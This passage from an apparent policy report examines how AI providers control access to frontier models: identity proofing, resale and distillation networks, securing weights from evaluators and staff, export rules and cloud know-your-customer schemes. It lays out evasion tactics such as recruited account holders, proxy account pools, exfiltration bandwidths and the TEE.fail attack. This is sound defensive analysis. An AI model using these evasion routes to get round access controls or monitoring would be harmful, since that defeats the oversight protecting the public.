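Identity proofing would not have stopped the group, because the contractor's employee was presumably a real person using a real name and would have passed even at IAL3.

A hardware key would have helped if the group did share the employee's credentials, but the employee could still have signed in for friends or typed in their questions.

The most important failure was probably in authorisation, which NIST leaves to the relying party. If guessing the model's location was enough to gain access, the vendor's environment must have let signed-in users use any model they could find. A service that checked every request against a list of people approved for Mythos Preview would have refused them even after they found the model.

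NIST's method for choosing assurance levels could have revealed this gap in advance if the list of user groups had included the evaluation vendor's staff. The announcement of who has access does not mention them.

Monitoring should also have caught the group sooner. Its members reportedly used the model regularly for two weeks, and Anthropic's statement suggests the company learned of this from the press.

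So many people were approved that some kind of leak was likely. A security executive said that thousands of people inside the approved companies probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). If each of 3,000 people independently has a 0.1% chance of misusing or sharing their access in a year, the rate assumed earlier for approved users, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 95%.

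### Networks of resold and fraudulent accounts

People resell access to ordinary models on a much larger scale. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February relied on commercial proxy services, which resell access through large pools of accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy the model with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the operators replaced it.

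Anthropic's September report gives these counts for later campaigns. The numbers of accounts and exchanges sometimes cover different periods.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent or proxy accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
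| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

These are Anthropic's own attributions, and its counts are hard to compare. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a June letter in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, made through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September report gives a much higher number of exchanges but no total for accounts.

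*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and noted that distillation is common in the industry. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused in September of buying harvested conversations. Alibaba had not responded to the reporters. The NSA, CISA and FBI have since supported the general accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

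Moonshot's case shows that the person using a model may not be the account holder. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data about a particular person. That customer thought he was using a Chinese model, so he had no reason to identify himself to Anthropic.

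Each account also sent few requests. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through the 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day, which is too few for any reasonable per-account limit to have caught.

Most buyers of resold access are not laboratories. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a market in China where students, professors, hobbyists and companies pay as little as 10% of the official price. The resellers, known as transfer stations, keep prices low by collecting free trial credits, splitting a $200 monthly subscription among several people, using stolen cards, and possibly selling records of customers' conversations.

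Identity checks have created another trade within this market. Qian reports that agents travel to poorer countries and recruit people to complete the checks. These recruits pass with their own identities, and the provider then sees only the transfer station's network address. In an earlier black market for verified accounts at Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by their eyes, iris scans sold for under $30. At that price, identities for all 5,380 accounts in Moonshot's network would cost at most about $161,000, which a large laboratory could easily afford.

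### Banning downstream use

The simplest response is to forbid customers from passing access on. OpenAI does not let Daybreak customers resell the service, pass other people's requests through it, embed it in products or give access to outside users. A company that also sells an AI product may turn on Daybreak only in projects that its own staff use.

A ban makes the limit clear to honest companies and lets the provider end a customer's access without first proving harm. It does little to stop people who already lie to get accounts. For example, the transfer stations sold Claude in China when Anthropic did not offer it there.

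A complete ban on passing access to others would make little sense for ordinary models, because many companies use an API mainly to build products for other people. A ban is more reasonable for models with reduced safeguards, but it would, for example, prevent a software company that scans its customers' code from using Daybreak in the product it sells, even though the company could use it on its own code.

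OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program* offers two ways around this. A partner can build approved capabilities into a product that performs limited tasks and returns selected results, or have its trained staff operate the model and give customers only the outcome. Both are sensible ways to reduce the risk, since customers never get unrestricted use of the model. But applying doesn't guarantee a place or a date, so a small software company could be left waiting while larger competitors such as Akamai, already a partner, develop similar products.

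### Passing each end user's identity to the provider

A software company could instead tell the provider which customer is behind each request. The least intrusive way is to give each customer a random number and attach it to all of that customer's requests. The provider could then block one abusive customer without shutting down the whole product, and could notice when one person splits a dangerous task into many harmless-looking questions.

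This is a small burden for an honest company, but a dishonest reseller could give one laboratory a thousand numbers. To prevent that, an independent CSP would have to proof each end user and sign an assertion addressed to the model provider. The reseller could pass the assertion along but not forge one.

Proofing everyone is much more expensive. Suppose a software company has 20,000 users, each check costs $2, and the check wrongly refuses 8% of honest people. The company would pay $40,000 and turn away 1,600 legitimate users, and others would leave before finishing. If the assertions contained names, the company would also give its customer list to the model provider, which might compete with it. The CSP can avoid that by sending pseudonyms instead.

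Even verified identities would not solve the problem of recruited account holders, because a transfer station could attach their assertions to other people's requests. Requiring a fresh sign-in with a hardware key for each session would make this harder, but it would be unreasonable to require that of someone summarising an invoice. Providers should therefore ask for customer numbers where end users can write their own instructions, and for verified identities only where the model has reduced safeguards.

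### Making resellers check their own customers

Alternatively, the reseller could check its customers and keep the records. Governments have considered requiring this of companies that resell computing power. This is better for privacy, and the reseller may know its customers well enough to notice something odd. But the reseller, like a careless model provider, has little incentive to be strict.

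A reseller may also be working for the people it is supposed to keep out. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. The service sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic believes its purpose was to collect training data. Such a reseller could produce perfect records of customer checks, so a provider should establish who owns a reseller before relying on its checks.

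Some intermediaries are legitimate businesses. Qian gives the example of OpenRouter, an aggregator that lets developers reach many companies' models through one service. But the NSA, CISA and FBI warn that Chinese companies have used aggregators, which automatically obscure information about who is making a request. An aggregator should be able to trace a suspicious request to a customer and act on it within, say, 24 hours, but it does not need to send the provider every customer's name.

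The cost would burden small resellers most. A compliance officer paid $100,000 a year would take up 10% of revenue at a reseller with sales of $1 million, but 0.1% at one with sales of $100 million. Providers can limit this burden by imposing the duty only on companies that sell open-ended access. The accounting company with its invoice button should be exempt.

### Monitoring and audits

The three US agencies recommend looking for accounts that use far more than their subscription normally supports, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large company. They also want model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare what they see, because the copying campaigns spread their requests across these services.

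A successful product launch can produce the same signs. Suppose a provider has 500,000 accounts, of which 5,000 are fraudulent, and its monitoring flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 4,500 fraudulent accounts and 4,950 honest ones, so more than half of the flagged accounts would be honest.

Anthropic may require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. This costs much less than checking everyone, and it puts the burden on accounts that already look suspicious. But at the 8% refusal rate, 396 of the 4,950 honest customers would fail. A software company's product could stop working for all its users because one employee's selfie was blurry. The provider should let an established business keep its access, at a reduced limit, while a person reviews the case.

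The agencies' advice to subtly alter answers for suspected copiers is worse for ordinary businesses than refusing to answer. In this example, more than half of the customers who received altered answers would be honest, and they might unknowingly pass the errors on to their own customers. If they were refused, they would at least know that something was wrong.

Monitoring requests can also miss harm that is obvious from the product itself. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating-app personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation showed the deception or how the studio made money. An auditor could have discovered the deception by comparing the instructions with the apps' claim that every match was human.

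Audits need to be unannounced, because the same studio had built its apps to behave differently when Apple and Google reviewed them. A provider could buy resold access anonymously, send a distinctive request and see which of its accounts the request came from. Each purchase would expose only the accounts in use at that moment, but it would prove resale.

Monitoring burdens honest companies partly by reducing confidentiality. It works better if the provider keeps requests for a while, but a software company may have promised its clients that nobody will keep theirs. For general access, the provider could keep only flagged requests. For access with reduced safeguards, it should insist on keeping records and refuse companies that cannot accept this.

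Uren expects efforts to disrupt the resale market to have little effect because resale is so profitable. He is probably right about ordinary models, but there is more reason for optimism about the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic says that Zhipu stopped trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills because the model's safeguards degraded the results, although it then turned to models with weaker safeguards, including a competitor's. Anthropic had also seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the public. Restricting access to known customers seems to prevent mass resale, so the main remaining danger is people inside or close to the approved organisations.

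### The example firm's outside contractor

The example firm's contractor is close to an approved organisation in this way. Suppose the firm has a model with reduced safeguards for its twelve analysts, and he joins the team for a six-week test of a client's website. An analyst could easily lend him an account or let him use a shared tool that sends requests to the model, and the provider would not know it had a thirteenth user.

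| Response | Effect on the contractor | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on downstream use | He gets only results that an analyst has produced and reviewed | Analysts' time, and slower work |
| Identity passed to the provider | A CSP proofs him, and his requests carry his own name | One identity check and one hardware key |
| Check by the firm | The firm confirms his contract, experience and end date | A few hours, but the firm has a reason to approve him quickly |
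| Monitoring | He works in a separate project that closes after six weeks | Some administration, and records of his requests |

The provider should combine the last three. The contractor would go through IAL2 identity proofing like the analysts, sign in with his own key, and have access only for the client's website. At the assumed annual rate of 0.1% per person, adding him raises the chance that at least one user misuses the model from 1.2% to 1.3%. This small increase is worth accepting to know who he is and to give the analysts less reason to lend him an account.

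The companies' current rules may not allow this. Anthropic expects outside testers to apply through their own firms. OpenAI limits Daybreak to the work of a customer's "own authorized team", which could be read to include or exclude a contractor. The firm should ask OpenAI for a written answer. Until the firm has permission, an analyst should run the model and give the contractor only the findings needed for this client.

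The firm must also make sure any shared tool checks each person's permission before sending a request. Otherwise, the contractor could reach the model just by finding the tool on the firm's network.

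## Releasing weights to outsiders and staff

A contractor who finds an unprotected tool on the example firm's network still has to send his questions to the model provider's servers, so the provider can cut him off once it notices. If the firm had a copy of the weights, he could take the file home and run the model there.

An analyst who downloads the weights goes through NIST's steps only once, before the download. After that she can use the model without signing in, so the provider can't refuse her a later session, and closing her account doesn't affect her copy. Zhang (2026) says in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that once people have downloaded the weights, a provider can no longer update the safety filters, withdraw access, monitor use or shut the model down.

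*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that recipients can also remove the model's own refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. A provider that sends out weights should therefore assume it is releasing a model with no safeguards, whatever tier the customer applied for.

After the download, the identity check is useful only for deterrence and tracing. A recipient may be less likely to share the file if the provider knows her real name, and if a copy turns up online, the provider has a list of people to investigate. But ordinary copies are identical, so a leaked file does not show who leaked it. The provider could mark each copy with a different secret pattern of tiny changes to the weights, then look for that pattern in a leaked copy. However, a recipient could weaken the pattern by training the model further, and two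 recipients could find it by comparing their files. If a rival laboratory runs the stolen copy privately, the provider may never see it.

The risk also lasts as long as the recipients keep their copies. If each of the example firm's twelve analysts has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one does is 1.2% in the first year and 5.8% over five years (1 − 0.999⁶⁰). An analyst who resigns but keeps her copy still adds to this risk.

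But a leak does less harm as freely available models catch up. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that such models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. A leak in the first month could give criminals something they can't get elsewhere, but by the fifth year it might hardly matter.

### Gated downloads

Many companies that publish open-weight models, including OpenAI with its gpt-oss models, let the public download the weights without asking who they are. Others use a gated download, in which the user must first fill in a form and accept a licence.

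Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lets publishers set up such a gate. The user logs in and agrees to share a username and email address. The publisher can add its own questions and either approve requests automatically or review each one. On Meta's form for Llama 3.1, applicants enter their name, date of birth, country, employer or university, and job title. They don't have to show a document for any of this, so the form falls short even of the current IAL1.

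A form like this gets honest users to read the terms and gives the company a contract to enforce. It does very little to stop someone who enters a false name. Llama's licence lets recipients redistribute the weights if they include a copy of the licence, so anyone Meta refuses can often download the same model from someone else's page.

Meta was more careful with the first LLaMA model in February 2023. Researchers had to apply for access, and Meta considered each application individually. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) classify this as accidental exposure and attribute it to human and technical errors and inadequate protections. "Accidental" seems too lenient, since the person who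 uploaded the model presumably did so deliberately. Better identity proofing would have given Meta a more reliable list of people who might have leaked the model, but it would not have enabled Meta to recover the file.

Open-weight models have become much more capable in sensitive fields since LLaMA. Zhang reports that when OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting.

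A publisher could require an identity check at IAL2 before each download. Just Security objects that export controls on open models would force their makers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which would defeat the purpose of open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. This objection is convincing for models that a company is willing to give to anyone. If a model is too dangerous to give to strangers, an identity check is not enough, because any approved recipient can publish the weights. The provider should keep those weights on its own servers.

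### Outside evaluators

Some outsiders have good reason to look inside a closed model. Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models for dangerous capabilities and for signs of pursuing goals their makers did not intend. If evaluators see only a model's answers, they can miss the cause of a problem. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving evaluators sufficient access, including to internal components where appropriate.

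Hurel and colleagues use three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators send questions and read answers. Grey-box access also shows them some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or lets them fine-tune the model. White-box access includes the weights, the architecture and the training data.

Hurel and colleagues' Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to different security risks. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access helps, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The table shows four of the matrix's eight risk columns, with a dash where the matrix has no rating.

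| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | – | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals, including weights | High | – | High | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Configuration, such as hidden instructions | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | High | – |
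| Evaluation data and results | – | Low | High | – |
| Tools and connected systems | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings draw on published research, reported incidents, and workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and there are too few public incidents to test them against.

They conclude that changing a model's internals is the riskiest type of access overall. But for a provider deciding whether to hand over weights, reading them is probably the bigger concern. If an evaluator damages a test copy on the provider's servers, the provider can delete it and start again, but it can't recover a copy the evaluator has taken. The dash in the last column for reading weights is also hard to justify, because someone who has copied the weights has permanent access.

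To prevent theft, Hurel and colleagues recommend environments that stop evaluators from exporting the weights, access limited to the agreed evaluation, reviewed session logs, and security screening of the evaluators' staff. They also suggest contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. A provider can't verify that the data was destroyed, since an evaluator could delete one copy and keep another, so the export restriction matters much more than the contract.

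An evaluator would sign in with a hardware key, run her own tests on machines that hold the weights, and take away only the results. Her credentials would expire when the evaluation ended.

This protects the weights but makes her somewhat less independent. A provider that runs the machines can see which tests she uses and could train its next model to pass them. For the most important evaluations, a government institute or another trusted host could run the environment, if it can protect the weights as well as the provider does.

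### The provider's own staff

Some employees need the weights to do their jobs, but a copy on a laptop is as hard to recall as a download. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their laptops.

NIST extends SP 800-63 for federal employees and contractors with a separate standard, FIPS 201, which adds rules for issuing and managing Personal Identity Verification (PIV) cards. FIPS 201 is the closest fit for a provider's staff because it is designed for employers that know their people, control their buildings and can investigate people before giving them access.

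Before a federal agency issues a card, it must confirm that the person needs one, check her fingerprints against FBI records and at least begin a background investigation. No official can issue a card alone. The employee uses the same card to enter buildings and sign in to computers, with a PIN or a fingerprint to show that it is hers. If she leaves without returning it, the agency normally has 18 hours to cancel it.

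A case at Google shows what such a card can and cannot do. US prosecutors charged a former engineer with stealing details of the company's AI computing systems to benefit Chinese companies. They alleged that while the engineer was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office entrance. A fingerprint check at the door would have exposed this, but it would not have stopped the theft, because the engineer was using his real identity and, according to prosecutors, took files that his job allowed him to see.

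### What to add for weights

A PIV card shows who an employee is, but a provider also has to control what she does with the weights.

**Two-person approval.** An employee who needs the weights states which model she wants, why, and for how long, and someone outside her team approves the request. The storage system should require signatures from both people's hardware keys, so that a manager cannot waive the rule. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it used two-party authorisation for access to its weights.

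Suppose 50 employees have access, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of being willing to steal the weights. The chance is 4.9% that at least one is willing, but only 0.12% that at least two are. The real benefit of requiring two people to approve each request is smaller, because a thief can deceive an honest colleague, and people who approve many requests stop reading them.

**A controlled environment.** Employees should work with the weights on machines that don't let them take a copy. Limiting outgoing traffic helps because the file is so large. An employee could copy one terabyte of weights over a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes, long before anyone cancelled her card. At 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take more than nine days, which gives the security team time to notice.

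**Logging.** The provider should record who opened the weights, who approved the access and how much data left the environment. It should store these records where the employees who run the system can't change them, and have someone compare the records with the approved requests.

**Vetting beyond identity.** The provider also needs to know about problems such as serious debts or undisclosed work for a competitor. Commercial background checks are limited, and the North Korean recruit at KnowBe4 passed one. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) suggest giving AI companies more access to the government's personnel vetting programmes. This would be valuable, but if those programmes excluded foreign nationals, companies would need another way to vet many of their researchers.

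The right amount of protection depends on who might want the weights. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels. The FAR.AI talk describes level 1 as protection against amateurs, level 3 against organised cybercriminals or insiders, and level 5 against a state that has made the company a priority target. A summary with the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack weights. Identity checks help only against attackers who are employees or pose as them, not against those who exploit a flaw in the software that runs the model.

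Keeping the weights in one place would not have protected the documents in the Google case. RAND has since extended its security levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. These are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

### Who checks the provider

Federal agencies must follow FIPS 201, but a provider that adopts it voluntarily can drop any part it finds inconvenient. Mitch and colleagues studied how the United States enforces security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that successful schemes need a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, compliance checks and penalties. Of these, voluntary adoption of FIPS 201 gives a provider only the requirements.

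They compare four approaches for AI companies:

| Approach | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Security as a condition of selling to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

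These are judgments based on case studies, 17 interviews and a literature review, not measured results. Mitch and colleagues leave the choice to policymakers, because it depends on how dangerous they think the models are.

Enforced standards seem justified for weights that could help someone attack a hospital or build a biological weapon, because most of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company. The standards should apply only to the few providers with such models, since a small company with an ordinary model could not afford the same inspections and would gain little from them.

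### How US export rules treat weights

The US export control list no longer has an entry for AI model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added one in January 2025 as part of its *AI Diffusion Rule*, a wider rule on AI exports. The entry covered certain advanced closed-weight models, meaning models whose weights the provider has not published. The rule also covered some weights produced outside the United States.

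Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's Government Accountability Office, confirmed in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the department's announcement was itself a rule, which the department was legally required to submit to Congress. A provider that exported controlled weights without a licence in those months could therefore have broken the rule, even though officials had orders not to enforce it.

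The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the rule was never enforced. Morrison Foerster identifies the removed entry for weights as 4E091, a number compliance staff may still find in older contracts and checklists.

The general export rules still restrict transfers of unpublished technology to embargoed countries, listed companies and certain military users, though they largely exclude published weights. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement by letter, as it did for two Anthropic models in June 2026. If such a letter arrived after a provider had sent weights to the example firm, the provider could not take them back, and the firm would have to deny its foreign analyst access to the file.

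Congress or BIS could introduce a new licensing system, but it would have limits too. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after publication only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and recommends designing any licensing system as if they might be speech. That would probably require, at a minimum, quick decisions and a right to challenge them in court.

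### Whether to send the weights to the example firm

The example firm wants the weights so that it can test clients whose networks have no internet connection. The provider has four options.

| Option | Control the provider keeps | Drawback for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Send the weights | None over the copy | It must protect the file indefinitely |
| Offer a controlled environment on the provider's machines | It can log use, limit output and end access | The client must let a copy of its code leave the network |
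| Lend a sealed machine that holds encrypted weights | It can let the machine's licence expire, if the seal holds | High cost, and someone must guard the machine |
| Suggest an open-weight model | None, but the model is already public | The model may find fewer flaws |

The provider should refuse to send the weights and offer the controlled environment instead. The firm has shown that it is competent and honest, but a 40-person company probably couldn't keep out a foreign intelligence service, which might find it easier to steal the weights from the firm than from the provider.

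The firm would load the client's code into an isolated part of the provider's system. Its analysts could query the model and run tests there but could not open the file that holds the weights. The identity checks can therefore stay at the levels suggested for a model with reduced safeguards. The provider should require IAL3 only for people who can read the weights.

The provider should also limit how much data the firm can take out. A daily limit of 100 megabytes for the whole firm is plenty for written reports, but removing one terabyte of weights would take about 27 years. Even a thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need almost seven years. The limit would not prevent distillation, so the provider still has to watch for thousands of questions that look like training data.

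For clients that will not let their code leave their network, the firm could run an open-weight model on a computer inside it. The model might miss some flaws, but using it creates no new risk of leaking weights, because anyone can already download them.

A sealed machine would let the firm use the better model on site. Its processor would decrypt the weights only inside a protected area that the user cannot read. However, in October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that defeats this kind of protection with physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000. The provider should lend such a machine only to a client, such as a power company, that has a well-guarded site and an unusually strong need, and should still collect it as soon as the test ends.

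The provider could reconsider the firm's request once an open-weight model is as good as its own at finding and exploiting flaws. A leaked copy would then give criminals little they could not already download.

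## Checking who rents the computers used for training

A developer that cannot get a model's weights can try to train its own model. This takes tens of thousands of AI chips, which most developers would have to rent from a cloud company. Renting out chips gives the supplier more control than selling them or releasing weights, because a cloud company can cut off a customer in the middle of a training run. But US law does not generally require cloud companies to verify who their customers are.

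### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require such checks for the largest customers. They adapted the rules that banks follow:

1. The government sets a threshold for the total number of operations (basic calculations) that a customer's rented chips perform. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million.
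2. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the cloud company identifies the business, its directors, and everyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it. It collects each owner's nationality, home address and government identity number, and checks the details against official registers. It also asks what the computing power is for and whether the customer will sublet it.
3. The cloud company records what it supplies or refuses above the threshold, and watches for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose.
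4. It reports high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs include a place on a sanctions list, unexplained funding, strong ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need.
5. It refuses service where the rules require. Foreign organisations under US export restrictions would need a licence to go above the threshold, and the government could order a cloud company to suspend a customer that broke the rules.

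A cloud company already bills by the chip-hour, so it can estimate the number of operations without looking at a customer's data. An Nvidia H100 chip might sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour. At that rate, performing a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the example firm rented 64 of these chips for two weeks to adapt an existing model, it would reach 0.03% of the threshold.

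Egan and Heim suggest warning customers when they reach 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached 100% without passing the check would lose access. They expect few honest customers to approach the threshold by accident, since most use either very little computing power or enormous amounts.

The threshold would need regular revision. If better methods halved each year the computing power needed for a given ability, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends that experts lower the threshold when tests show that a model has reached a known level of ability with less computing power. No threshold of this kind would catch small specialised models, some of which already raise concerns about chemical weapons.

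*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies, besides checking customers and keeping records, should also help protect models from theft, check what developers tell regulators, and cut off those who break the rules. The paper argues that a cloud company could probably tell large-scale training from ordinary use of a finished model, and measure its size, using technical data it mostly has already. The company could then catch a developer that under-reported the size of a training run. Without access to the developer's code and data, it could not confirm which data the developer trained on or whether the developer had run a particular safety test.

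### One company in three NIST roles

In NIST's terms, the cloud company is usually the CSP, the verifier and the relying party at once.

| NIST role | What the cloud company does | What NIST's rules leave out |
|---|---|---|
| CSP | Proofs the people who own and administer the account, and registers their authenticators | The customer itself, which is nearly always a company |
| Verifier | Checks an administrator's hardware key when she signs in | The programs that start and manage training jobs |
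| Relying party | Decides how much computing power to supply | Any limit on total use |

The cloud company therefore has to add the kind of business check described earlier for model providers. IAL2 and AAL2, the levels suggested for the example firm's rented machines, are only a minimum for the account's administrators.

NIST's model fits the timing of the decision less well. A relying party normally decides on access when someone signs in, but a training job can run for weeks afterward. The cloud company has to decide again as use accumulates, which is why there are warnings at 50% and 80%.

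Combining the roles also leaves no other company that relies on the check and might notice if it was careless. The cloud company has a reason to be careless, because a customer near the threshold may be worth more than $100 million to it. Banks had a similar incentive. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Egan and Heim recommend substantial penalties for cloud companies too, and suggest rewards for employees who report violations.

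### The rule proposed in January 2024

The Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule in January 2024 to implement two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed the first, about cyberattacks launched from rented servers, in January 2021, and Joe Biden signed the second, about AI, in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) sets out the main duties.

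| Subject | What the rule would have required |
|---|---|
| Companies covered | US companies that rent out processing, storage or networks, and their US resellers, but not their foreign subsidiaries |
| Information from every customer | Name, address, means and source of payment, email address, phone number and the internet addresses used |
| Verification | Only foreign customers, and foreign people who control a customer or own at least 25% of it |
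| Records | Kept for two years after a customer last used or closed the account |
| Foreign resellers | The same checks, with the US company ending the relationship within 30 days if it learned that a reseller was not making them |
| Large training runs | A report to the department when a foreign person trains a model that could help with cyberattacks |

Under the proposal, cloud companies could design their own checks as long as these gave them a "reasonable belief" about who each foreign customer was. The department asked whether it should refer them to SP 800-63. The proposal left out national identity numbers as too burdensome, but NIST requires a government identifier at every IAL, so a cloud company could have met the rule's minimum without reaching even IAL1.

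Limiting verification to foreigners was a more serious weakness. A foreign laboratory could have opened an account through an American shell company and hidden its owners, and the cloud company would have had to verify what it was told only if it suspected a foreign owner. If the example firm had rented machines under this rule, the cloud company would have collected its details without verifying them. If the founder who owns 30% were foreign, the cloud company would have had to verify that founder's identity, but not that of the foreign analyst, who owns nothing.

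Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the New Rules Regulating Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) explains that a cloud company had to report a training run within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. "Knowledge" included being aware that such a run was highly probable, so a company could not avoid the duty by deliberately ignoring the facts. The report had to identify the customer and disclose that the run existed.

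The department planned to publish the technical conditions for a reportable model separately. Biden's order temporarily defined one as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster in a single data centre that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second.

### What became of the rule, and what replaced it

The Commerce Department has not put the 2024 rule into force. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not finalised. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs and the checks by foreign resellers. His own 2021 order, the basis for checking foreign customers, remains in effect, so the department could still finalise that part of the rule.

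Congress has tried to close the gap through export law instead. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require a licence when a foreign person uses controlled technology over a network, if that use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Caixin Global, *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips*, 2026). An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but not the Senate.

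The Act is still not law. CongressDocket's *H.R. 2683 Remote Access Security Act* lists no action after 13 January, when the bill reached the Senate, and FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it in late June as a pending bill. It will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The Act does not require cloud companies to check their customers, but they would need to do so to know when a licence was necessary. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns that the Act could disrupt compliance systems that cloud companies built on nearly 20 years of advice that renting out computing power is not an export. The Act's text, printed in Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), applies to any "foreign person", although one sponsor told the House that this meant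 people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. As written, the Act could let the department restrict the example firm's foreign analyst.

The export rule that BIS issued in November 2026 is already in force. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the centre will supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS aimed the rule at data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster notes that centres already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

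The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed that the export rules use. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, which would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore affects much smaller customers than Egan and Heim's scheme would, but only those from certain countries. It also doesn't require anyone to report a training run.

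To comply, a data centre has to trace each large customer to its ultimate parent company. Checking the passport of the employee who opened the account would not help, because a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could employ only Singaporeans.

Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Two House members introduced it in June. Voluntary reporting would help most at companies that already check their customers carefully.

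### A training run split among five suppliers

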